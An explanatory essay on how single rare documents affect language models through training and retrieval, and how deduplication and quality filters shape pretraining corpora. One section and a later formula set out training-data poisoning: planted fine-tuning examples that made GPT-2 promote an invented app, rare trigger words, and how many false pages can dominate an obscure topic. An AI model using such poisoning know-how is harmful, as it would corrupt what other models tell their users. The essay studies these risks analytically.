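# How rare training documents influence language models, and whether this can be exploited

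## What is meant by a rare training document, and why might it matter more than others?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and it writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these by training the model on a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of writing taken mostly from the web. A leading model's corpus holds trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so any single web page is a tiny fraction of it and might be expected to have no noticeable effect on the model.

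A rare training document contains something that almost no other text in the training corpus has. Writers and security researchers have taken an interest in such documents for much the same reason. If a model can learn something from only one document, its author has some control over what the model learns.

### How a model learns from text

Training is a long series of guesses. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The penalty for a bad guess is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. A model that gave it one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.)

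The program then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This shift is one gradient update, and it averages over a batch of many texts. For example, in *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 124 million weights. Training used 2.5 billion tokens in 9,536 updates, each averaged over 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. A passage of 194 tokens therefore supplied 0.074% of the predictions in its batch.

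Averaging reduces a document's influence more than one might expect. The gradient of the row that held the passage was, on its own, about four times as large as that of the whole batch (2.15 against roughly 0.5). Different rows push the weights in different directions, so much of their effect cancels in the average, leaving mostly what the rows have in common.

Pretraining on the corpus produces a model that continues text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers fine-tuning on example questions and answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Post-training uses far less text, so a single example influences the model more than it would in pretraining.

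Documents can also influence a chatbot's answers through retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. A chatbot with web search fetches a document when the user asks a question and adds it to the model's input. *AI is part of your online audience* gives the example of a new software library: a model with online search can find the documentation immediately and use it to write code, and the same pages may later enter pretraining data. When a chatbot repeats a blog post, readers can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was trained on the post or the chatbot retrieved it.

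### Three kinds of rarity

People may call a document rare because it contains a rare string, states a rare fact, or is atypical text. A rare string is a sequence of characters that occurs almost nowhere else. For example, one of the passages that Speck and Shepard put into training consisted of random keyboard characters. A rare fact is a claim that few documents make, however they word it. Another of their passages was about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in their 2.5 billion training tokens. Atypical text differs in form from most of the corpus, as a press announcement entirely in capitals does.

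A document can have one of these properties without another. An anecdote about wild donkeys that steal a hiker's lunch reports a rare fact in ordinary English, while a table of national capitals is atypical in form but contains facts found in every atlas. A document can also combine these properties. For a third passage, Speck and Shepard invented a person named Gizmo Harrington. The name occurs nowhere in their corpus, so the passage contained both a rare string and claims found in no other document.

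### With the document and without it

A document's counterfactual influence is the difference in a model's output between training with the document and without it. A document in the corpus can be true and well written and still have no influence.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this measurable. They looked first at what a document does to the model's predictions of that same document. For a document x, a training procedure A and random subsets S of the corpus, they define

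mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that contain x − average of M(A(S), x) over subsets S that do not

where M is the share of x's tokens that the model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 small models on each of three corpora, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. Any one document therefore went to about 100 of the models, and the other 300 or so never saw it.

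Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on an announcement in capitals got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models trained without it. For two notices about stock options, written to a template that many other pages share, the difference was about 3.6 points each. A likely reason, which *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes in general terms, is that adding a text may change little when near-copies already shape the model's behaviour on it. The 65-point figure overstates what a single page does to a commercial model, because Zhang and colleagues ran through their data 60 times and developers with massive corpora usually make far fewer passes.

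The same subtraction can measure how much training on one document changes the model's loss on another. Authors and attackers care about this effect on other text, since neither gains much from a model that only predicts their own page well. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the subtraction to retrieval by removing one piece of supplied information, sampling four more answers, and checking whether they still match the original answer. Information that only confirms what the model would have answered anyway counts as non-influential.

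Retraining a large model hundreds of times takes too much compute, so researchers mostly estimate a document's influence from gradients, using a family of methods called influence functions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to estimate which pretraining documents causally affect a finished model's completions. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), leaving out one example among millions will generally not change overall behaviour much, but some examples still matter more than others for a particular test case. But Speck and Shepard cite 2022 work by Bae and colleagues, who found that influence functions do not approximate the effect of retraining without a given example.

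Speck and Shepard therefore did the retraining, running 32 models in matched sets. The models in each set were bit-for-bit identical until update 200, when each received different text in one row of one batch. Fifty updates later, the models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than those that had not, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, in all eight repetitions. A single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 4% on average. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage. They also detected no change in the models' loss on held-out text.

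In that last comparison, only the result for the invented person is strong evidence of forgetting. The final test could have detected an effect of 0.025 nats for that person, so it would probably have found the original effect of 0.039 if that effect hadn't shrunk. For the real person, the threshold was 0.079, well above the original effect, so the null result is very weak evidence. The passages also arrived very early, with more than 9,000 updates still to come, and a text that arrived near the end would have had less time to fade. Still, the scarcity that makes a text irreplaceable may also limit its influence, because the model may see its content only once.

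### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the case for rare documents runs as follows.

1. Nonsense drops out. Filters discard much of it before training, and averaging cancels much of the rest, since one piece of gibberish does not push the weights the same way as the next.
2. Common facts do not depend on any one document. If ten thousand pages name the capital of France, neither deleting one nor adding one makes a noticeable difference.
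3. A single text can therefore matter only where it supplies something that the rest of the corpus lacks.
4. An attacker can write such a text too, and on a subject or string that nobody else uses the attacker's version has no competition.

The first step is less precise than it sounds. In Speck and Shepard's runs, the random characters changed the batch's gradient more than either passage of fluent prose did (by 2.46% of its size, against about 2.2%), because gibberish is hard to predict and bad predictions drive updates. Better support for this step is that models retain little gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest texts in their corpora, many of them badly formatted, had low memorisation scores because even the models trained on them could not learn them well.

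The second step concerns one document at a time. It gives no comfort about someone who can publish five thousand of them.

The third point concerns only where influence is possible. Even if only rare texts can matter, it doesn't follow that they do. The passage about the invented person was as rare as a text can be, and it faded anyway. Rarity is at best a necessary condition for influence, so the question is what else is needed.

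### Writing for AIs

Much of the argument first reached a general audience as advice to writers. In *You Should Write More Online* (2024), Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a long record of writing on AI, claimed that much of the value of writing now lies in getting material into language models, and that people who stop publishing erase their facts, values and preferences from future models. Marginal Revolution reprinted the remark that August in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024).

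*Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, an essay from around the end of 2024, advises writers to avoid easily documented facts, syntheses of other documents, politics and current news, because the web already has plenty of each. It recommends recording what nobody else has, such as odd incidents, tacit knowledge, and failed attempts and why they failed. Its ideal example is a farmer's account of building a fence, written in an African language nearly absent from the web, that includes the rejected materials and the village gossips' comments. Such an account would be rare in every sense above. The essay also warns that long quotations can trigger deduplication, the removal of copied text before training, which may remove the whole document containing them.

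Gwern offers all this as speculation from general principles, with no experiment behind it. But he remarks that his essay, though a tiny fraction of the corpus, is probably a nontrivial percentage of all the writing online about its exact topic. The third step of the argument requires that a document's influence depend, at least sometimes, on its share of the topic rather than its share of the corpus.

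The economist Tyler Cowen made a related case in a Bloomberg column at the start of 2025. He thinks that someone writing for AIs can leave out the background a human beginner would need, because the models already have it. This advice applies the second step to writing style. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, which brought both men's views to literary readers later that year, leaves open whether an author's influence would grow from one generation of models to the next or shrink as models come to rely less on human text.

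In *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is mostly unconvinced that writing for AIs can change what they believe. He imagines publishing a good argument for atheism. If a future model takes a weighted average of everything in its corpus, his essay is "a drop in the ocean of millennia of musings". If the model is capable enough and reasons the question out for itself, it will go far beyond anything he could add. Such writing would matter only in a "sweet spot" between the two, and he does not see what theory of AI motivation would provide one. He also expects the question to be moot, because companies will settle a subject as touchy as religion in post-training rather than leave it to the corpus.

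I think his dilemma holds for arguments but not for observations. Religion is a very common subject, so the second step already predicts that one more document about it would have little effect. A superior reasoner can improve on an argument for atheism, but it cannot deduce what the gossips said about the fence. If some documents avoid both problems, the obvious place to look for them is among reports of things that only the author saw.

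Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, disagrees with Gwern more directly. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he argues that ideas enter models because many people repeat them. His example is "glue work", a name that Tanya Reilly's talk popularised for the unrewarded coordination that holds teams together. GPT-5 uses the term at once when asked about coordination work. Far more people know the phrase than know the talk, and models read discussion of the original "in much greater quantities" than the original itself. He advises writing more, keeping the work outside paywalls, and hoping that others pass it on.

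This doesn't contradict the third step, because the two views measure different things. A model trained without Reilly's talk, but with the discussion of it, would very likely still use the phrase "glue work". If she had never given the talk, the phrase might have stayed obscure. Counterfactual influence in the technical sense covers only the first comparison. A text can also influence a model through other people's texts, but once it has succeeded in this way, its content is no longer rare.

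It is also unclear how much an author gains even if a text does get into a model's weights. Suppose someone has published an excellent method for writing letters to a bank. A customer who has never heard of the author benefits only if training made the model apply the method unprompted, which takes much more than storing it. A newcomer also competes with people who have built up a public body of work over decades, and developers may scrutinise text from after the release of ChatGPT more strictly. The author could instead give the written method to an existing model, or let the model find it through search. Retrieval works the same day and seems the better option for most practical purposes.

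### The attacker's version

AI researcher Theia Vogel drew the security conclusion before most of this debate began, in the vgel.me post *I'm worried about adversarial training data*. The post is probably from 2023, judging by the models it discusses. Vogel observes that anyone can plant text in a company's training data by posting it on the public internet, without breaking into the company. At worst, the text has to get past a deduplication script. As far as Vogel knew, developers were filtering out low-quality text but taking few precautions against malicious text.

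Vogel could not afford to pretrain a model and tested fine-tuning instead, mixing copies of one planted question and answer, which promoted an invented app, into a set of 51,760 ordinary ones. With 10 copies, GPT-2 did not give the planted answer consistently. With 100 copies, or 0.2% of the set, it did, and it also recommended the app in response to reworded questions and unrelated ones, including a request for a flight. An earlier post on vgel.me had suggested that more examples would be needed, saying that even simple fine-tuning tends to take thousands.

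This experiment is weak evidence for the fourth step. The model was tiny, the post gives a handful of replies rather than a success rate, and the planted examples were exact copies, which deduplication is designed to remove. They also entered at a stage that ordinary web pages don't reach, as Vogel acknowledges. The experiment does show a planted claim spreading to questions that its text never mentioned.

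Gwern advises against trying to manipulate models with forged prophecies or fiction posing as fact. He thinks current models recognise such text as fake, but that serious research might find versions that work, possibly ones no human could write by hand. A simpler attack might only need a rare trigger word, without deceiving the model. In October 2025, a commenter on the Hacker News thread *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* suggested this to explain a report that the number of poisoned documents an attack requires barely grows with the size of the model or its corpus. The commenter reasoned that if the word that sets off the planted behaviour is very rare, the amount of other text should not matter. This is a guess, but researchers can test it by varying how rare the word is.

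## What do deduplication and quality filters remove, and what do they leave?

Most text on the web is never used to train a language model. Developers run crawled pages through a pipeline of programs that extract the text, remove copies, discard pages that look like poor training material and set how often the rest appears in training. The argument about rare documents assumes that this process removes nonsense, and it does remove a great deal. But the programs mostly measure form and wording, so they leave common facts repeated many times and discard some text that is both rare and true.

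Companies often keep secret how they deduplicate and filter their data, so the best evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of the web in Common Crawl, a public archive. The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained a model with 501 billion weights.

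### From crawled page to training text

Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers. The first step is text extraction, which strips out menus, adverts and page code. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two common extractors on the same 10,000 archive files. One produced 54.6 billion English tokens and the other 35.5 billion. Small models trained on the smaller output scored better on benchmarks, so presumably much of the text it left out was clutter. Reflection wrote its own extractor because the open ones often garble or drop mathematics and code.

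Exact deduplication comes next. The program gives each document a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. This cut Reflection's 245 billion pages to 97 billion. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, shrank from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion at the same stage. Common Crawl repeatedly revisits the same sites, so its archive holds many copies of pages that never changed.

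Reflection then sorted the pages by subject and language and put them through near-duplicate removal, rule filters and quality classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the amounts left after each stage, here in trillions of tokens and without the non-English pages:

| Web text | At the start | After near-duplicate removal | After rule filters | After quality classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
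| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none applied) |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 |

About a third of the science and engineering text survived, but less than 7% of the other English text did. Before considering their specific contents, a travel diary is therefore much less likely to survive than a chemistry tutorial.

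Rule filters test countable features of a page, such as its length or its share of repeated lines. One widely used rule requires at least two very common words, such as "the". A page of random characters will fail this test, so the rule removes most plain gibberish. But the rule applies to the whole page, so an odd product code inside an ordinary article gets through.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

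A changed date is enough to change a page's hash, so near-copies need another method. Most pipelines use MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. It begins by listing every run of n consecutive words in a document, called its n-grams. FineWeb uses runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that occur in either. (Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard similarity.)

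Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each document. A hash function turns every five-word run into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. If we pool the distinct runs of two documents, each run is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same smallest number exactly when both contain the run that produced it, which happens with probability s, the fraction of the pooled runs that they share.

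FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and divides the resulting numbers into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. For r numbers per bucket and b buckets, the probability builds up as follows:

- All the numbers in a given bucket agree: s^r
- At least one number in that bucket differs: 1 − s^r
- Every bucket contains a difference: (1 − s^r)^b
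- At least one bucket agrees completely: 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With r = 8 and b = 14, the chance that two documents with a similarity of 0.75 match in any given bucket is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance that they match in none of the 14 buckets is 0.90^14, or about 0.23, so the program has a 77% chance of flagging the pair. That chance is 98.8% at a similarity of 0.85 and about 5% at 0.5.

Changing one word in fifteen, spread evenly through an article, lowers its similarity to the original to about 0.5, because each changed word breaks up to five runs. Most readers would call the two versions the same article, but FineWeb's settings would usually keep both.

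Other developers identify near-copies differently. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese retailer JD.com on its own model, gives a similarity threshold of 0.9, which leaves more near-copies in the data. Reflection uses MinHash only to find candidate duplicates. It then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, but skips this check for some very long documents and highly repetitive groups.

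Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. FineWeb keeps one at random. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the most recently crawled copy, while Reflection ranks copies by source and quality. The choice matters when the copies contain different facts. If a newspaper corrects one wrong figure in a long article, MinHash will almost certainly match the two versions, and FineWeb's rule is as likely to keep the uncorrected version as the corrected one.

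If documents A and B each match document C, FineWeb groups all three and keeps only one, even if A and B don't match each other. It therefore removes some documents that don't closely resemble the one it keeps. But many developers have deduplicated each data source separately, and *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) points out that this leaves duplicates across sources.

### Repeated wording and repeated facts

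"The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris has been the French capital for centuries" state the same fact, but they share no five-word sequence, so MinHash treats their similarity as zero. If ten thousand pages each name the French capital in different words, MinHash keeps them all.

Deduplication thus removes repeated wording but leaves documents that state the same fact in different words. The second step of the argument holds because common facts still appear in many documents after filtering. If filters left only one statement of each fact, a page about Paris would be as hard to replace as the only account of a village fence.

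Early research on deduplication also focused on exact wording. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* cites a 2021 finding by Lee and colleagues that removing duplicated text made models memorise less and made pretraining more efficient. In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduce a passage far more often when the training data contains many copies of it. A model that can no longer recite a passage may still have learned the facts in it from other pages.

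MinHash deduplication can remove a rare fact if the wording around it is common. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that MinHash is very good at finding templated documents, such as licences in which only the names differ. Suppose a museum publishes a 300-word notice for every gift it receives, and the notices differ only in one word for the object and one for the donor. Any two notices have a similarity of about 0.93, so MinHash will almost certainly group them all and keep only one, even if each notice is the only record of its gift.

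Pages built from the same template can escape deduplication if they contain many different numbers, because the numbers break up the five-word runs that MinHash compares. Li and colleagues found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, including tax calculators for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for different states. To remove them, they added semantic deduplication, which compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each document's meaning. This removed 19.4% of the documents that MinHash had left. They describe the templated pages as semantically equivalent, which may be fair if the aim is to teach a model what a tax page looks like, but the pages can state different facts, such as the tax rates of different districts.

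Semantic deduplication also makes many mistakes. Li and colleagues checked its matches against labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The false positive rate was 37.5% even among the most similar pairs, with scores from 0.99 to 1, and 85% for scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Specialist documents are especially likely to be matched wrongly because they share so much terminology. The team therefore removed a document only if it had several matches, which lowered the two rates to 28% and 44%. They kept semantic deduplication because models trained without it did worse on benchmarks, so developers will probably still have reason to remove templates.

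After removing duplicates, some developers add paraphrases. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* uses a language model to rewrite high-quality web passages in varied styles and as questions and answers. A fact that appeared on one page can then appear in the training data in several wordings, provided the page scored well enough to be rewritten.

### Are unique pages better or worse?

Removing more copies from a corpus may do little to improve the models trained on it. Penedo and colleagues expected each removal to help when they built FineWeb. They compared all 96 snapshots with each other, starting from the newest and working backwards, and removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Models trained on a sample of the remaining 4 trillion tokens did little better than models trained on data with all the copies left in.

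To find out why, the team trained two models on text from a single snapshot from late 2013. One was trained on the roughly 31 billion tokens that the procedure had kept. The other was trained on text from a pool of 171 billion tokens that the procedure had thrown out, which the team had deduplicated only within that snapshot. The model trained on the discarded text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found that the kept text had more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

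The order of deduplication explains much of this. If a page from 2013 was still online years later, the procedure kept a newer copy and deleted the old one. That left the 2013 snapshot with pages that had no later copy, many of which had probably vanished because nobody wanted them. The good pages were still in the corpus, but they now had one copy each, like the junk, so junk made up a larger share of the total.

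FineWeb's final version removes copies only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online unchanged can appear once for every snapshot that includes it. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands, and that removing them from groups of fewer than about a hundred can do harm.

The 2013 experiment also influenced FineWeb's rule filters. To find useful rules, Penedo and colleagues needed examples of good and bad text. For the bad text they used the 2013 snapshot after deduplication against all the others, which consisted of pages without later copies. They looked for features that were more common there, tested 16 rules and adopted three, which discard a page if:

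- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. They are reasonable rules for catching junk, but a poem, a glossary or a transcribed price list could easily fail one of them, and people use these forms to record things that appear nowhere else.

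A year later the group used the number of copies to decide how often a model should see a document. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) removed copies across all snapshots of a corpus covering more than a thousand languages, but recorded how many copies each surviving document had had. They then added several copies of some documents back, which they call rehydration. An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues gave the most copied documents the most weight. Documents with two to five copies appeared three times in training, and those with more than a thousand appeared ten times.

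For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues calculated what share of documents their quality filters removed at each number of copies. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages with no copies and the most copied pages, and the smallest share of pages in between. Most of the other languages they checked had the same U-shaped pattern, so the data did not support giving the most weight to the most copied pages. They instead gave a weight of 10 to the copy count with the lowest removal rate and a weight of 1 to every copy count with an above-average rate. Rehydration, which repeats documents according to these weights, generally improved the models.

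On average, pages with no copies or a vast number of copies are more likely to be junk. The removal rates come from filters that mostly test format, so treating them as a measure of quality is a little circular. However, Penedo and colleagues also trained models on pages with different numbers of copies, and the results closely matched the removal rates, so the pattern seems to be real for whole groups of pages.

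It is much weaker evidence about an individual page. Machine-made spam and a farmer's only account of building a fence can both have a copy count of one, and under the French weights each would appear once even after passing every filter. An article that a handful of sites reprinted might appear ten times. This gives some support to Goedecke's advice to hope that others pass one's writing on, since even plain copying can make a text appear more often in a corpus weighted like FineWeb2.

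### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document, and the examples used to train it determine which documents score well. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 to grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on their value for teaching up to grade-school level. They then trained a classifier to predict those grades and kept the pages it scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

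Other developers' filters favor different kinds of text. The classifier for DCLM, another open corpus from 2024, was trained on sample instructions for AI assistants and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Gowtham and colleagues combined it with a second classifier, trained to prefer pages similar in content to practice questions from nine benchmarks. Their corpus includes any page that either classifier accepts.

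Classifiers remain popular because they improve benchmark scores. For models with 1.7 billion weights, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Penedo and colleagues also compared the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did worse than the one trained on FineWeb on Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8) and general web pages (18.3 against 14.5), but better on academic papers (10.2 against 12.2). The classifier had increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about travel, business and entertainment. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival corpus, the three largest subjects made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5% of theirs.

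A grading scheme like this works against Gwern's advice to writers. A hiker's story about donkeys that steal lunches contains almost nothing useful for a school lesson, and it gets no points for being rare. A clear explanation of photosynthesis scores well even if the corpus already has a million of them. The documents that the argument identifies as potentially influential are therefore among the most likely to be missing from a corpus like FineWeb-Edu.

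A page that fails one classifier may still pass another. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on pages that its staff had marked as clearly good or bad. In effect, DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test set was small and deliberately difficult, and Reflection had its own classifier to promote, so these figures don't show that the older classifiers are useless. They do suggest that developers disagree about which pages are good, which gives an unusual document several chances to enter some company's training data.

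### Unusual formats

The clearest figures on how much text filters remove are for technical writing. Reflection ran a standard set of filtering rules, derived from those for DeepMind's Gopher model, on the mathematics, code and science pages that its own process had selected. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject. The total, about 1.8 trillion tokens, is 13% of all the unique text in Reflection's final training mixture.

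Li and colleagues traced similar losses to particular thresholds. One of the usual rules discards pages in which letters make up less than 80% of the characters, including pages full of formulas. They lowered the limit to 26%, halved the minimum length from 50 words to 25 and exempted mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. With these changes, 87.3% of documents passed, compared with 32.6% under the original rules. Not all of the additional text was valuable, as a classifier at the next stage removed about a third of what the looser rules had let through.

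Filters can also remove part of a page and keep the rest. *FLUX* deletes individual lines that look like boilerplate. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores every sentence of the documents it keeps and deletes the low-scoring ones, so an author's odd aside could disappear from an essay that is otherwise left intact. For scanned documents, Reflection removes pages that a classifier rates as low in information, such as indexes and bare lists of references. An index may, however, be one of the few places where an obscure name occurs.

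Some recent pipelines try to compensate by favoring unusual documents among those that pass the earlier filters. Li and colleagues sorted their documents into about 49,000 groups by meaning and gave each document a diversity score, which is higher in sparse groups far from the others. This score counts for 40% of a document's sampling weight, and quality counts for the rest.

### Small languages and the final mixture

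A page that passes the filters may still go unused, because at the last stage developers mix their sources and decide how many times to use each. In Reflection's mixture, 13.7 trillion unique tokens became 23.8 trillion training tokens. On average, the model trained on code 2.3 times, science and engineering text 2.1 times and the English web 1.5 times. It trained on the non-English web only 0.71 times, so at least 29% of the non-English web text that passed the filters went unused.

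Other developers remove some documents much earlier, based on their language. The web pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* keeps only documents that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese. If Gwern's ideal text, the African farmer's account, were in another language, the pipeline would remove it before any quality filter ran.

FineWeb2 is the best evidence of what happens when developers try to include small languages. Its language classifier covers about 1,880 languages, and text in any other language is discarded or mislabelled. Even a correct label may have low confidence. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best models with a confidence threshold of about 0.3, which removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. With a loose threshold, more than 90% of the pages labelled as a small language can actually be in a large language that resembles it.

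The resulting corpus has 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. For 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online. The language classifier also learned many of these languages mainly from Bible translations, so it may fail to recognise everyday writing that doesn't resemble scripture.

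Some developers relax their rules for small languages. *CulturaX (2023)*, a corpus in 167 languages, removes duplicates only in languages with more than 100,000 documents, which is about half of them. In a language with only a few hundred documents, each page that survives filtering makes up a noticeable share of the training data in that language. If influence depends on a document's share of its topic, such a page might be unusually influential, but any given page is unlikely to make it into the corpus.

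### Checking whether text is true

Few of these steps check whether a document is true. Li and colleagues found that their quality classifier rejected documents mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and other faults of form, rather than for factual errors. Gan and colleagues compared open pipelines and found that DCLM and the older corpus C4 don't assess factual accuracy at all, and that FineWeb does so only in part.

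Newer pipelines include accuracy in their scores. Gan and colleagues had several large language models give a sample of documents a combined grade for accuracy, reasoning and expression, then trained a model with 300 million weights to predict that grade. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also lists factual accuracy among its criteria. This should help catch errors about well-known subjects such as Paris, since a large model can compare the claims with what it has already learned. It can't check a claim about an event that only the author witnessed, and a much smaller model trained on its grades probably relies on how accurate text usually looks. These filters may therefore keep a well-written false claim about an obscure subject and remove a badly written true one.

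## Why does one more copy of a common fact change so little?

Even after filtering, training data contains thousands of differently worded pages that name Paris as the capital of France. A model learns the fact from the first ones it trains on. Later ones change the model very little, because the size of an update depends on how wrong the model's prediction was, and by then the prediction is almost right.

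### The push from a single token

The last layer of a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If y is the token that actually came next, the loss is

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j e^(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to any one score gives

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

where t_i is the target: 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 work on how updates spread, writes these targets as a "one-hot vector".) The gradient at the output is simply the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so it raises the right token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each wrong token's score in proportion to the probability that token had.

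If a model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is", the loss on that token is 0.02 nats and the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.02. If a page about an obscure village names the founder of its school, and the model gave that name a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 nats and the gradient has a magnitude of 0.999, about 50 times as large.

These figures are for single tokens. A new page about Paris adds almost nothing by stating that it is the capital of France. But the page may also contain an unfamiliar street name or an unusual phrase, and those tokens affect the model as much as surprising tokens in any other document.

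A push in one context also has to reach others if it is to affect the model's answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on chatbots that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of one training example on the prediction in a different context x′:

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the output gradient derived above, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. K measures how much the two contexts depend on the same weights, so it is large when a weight change that helps in one context also shifts the scores in the other. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

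Because these terms multiply, a statement the model already predicts well has almost no effect in any context. A surprising statement has a large G, but it still affects only contexts where K is large.

The term A widens the gap further. With only two possible answers and all else equal, the rise in the right answer's log-probability is proportional to (1 − p)², so the 50-fold difference in push becomes about a 2,500-fold difference in effect.

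However, this difference is in relative gains, and the rare name starts with a probability near zero. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, a single exposure produced an average gain of 4%. That gain would raise the probability of the founder's name from 0.001 to 0.00104, so the model would still hardly ever produce it.

### When documents disagree

The same arithmetic applies when documents contradict each other. Suppose that n pages complete a sentence with the true answer, m pages complete it with one particular false answer, and the model gives the false answer a probability of p. Each true page pushes the false answer's score down by p, and each false page pushes it up by 1 − p. The pushes balance when

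n · p = m · (1 − p), so p = m / (n + m)

This is also the value of p that minimises the total loss, −m ln p − n ln(1 − p). The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For one false page and for 250 that agree with each other, the false answer's share would be:

| True pages on the subject | Share with 1 false page | Share with 250 false pages |
|---|---|---|
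| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 96% |
| 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The formula doesn't include the trillions of other tokens in the corpus, so in this idealised case a page's influence depends only on its share of the topic, as the third step of the argument requires. The suggestion that a very rare trigger word makes poisoning easier is based on the same reasoning.

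By the same formula, one more true page lowers the false answer's share by about 0.0000025 percentage points if there are already 100,000 true pages and 250 false ones. If there are only ten true pages and still 250 false ones, one more true page lowers it by 0.37 points, roughly 150,000 times as much.

How often a model gives a false answer depends on how the program picks tokens. If it samples them in proportion to their probabilities (a temperature of 1), a false answer with a share of 0.25% appears about once in 400 attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would never give that answer. If there were ten true pages and 250 false ones, greedy decoding would give the false answer every time.

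Real models do match frequencies to some extent, at least before post-training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. When base models, which have had no post-training, answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence reliably matched their accuracy, so answers given 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time.

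Their explanation resembles the balance of pushes. If such answers were right only 60% of the time, lowering their probability would reduce the model's loss. Pretraining should produce an improvement that simple, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give an answer before it starts writing.

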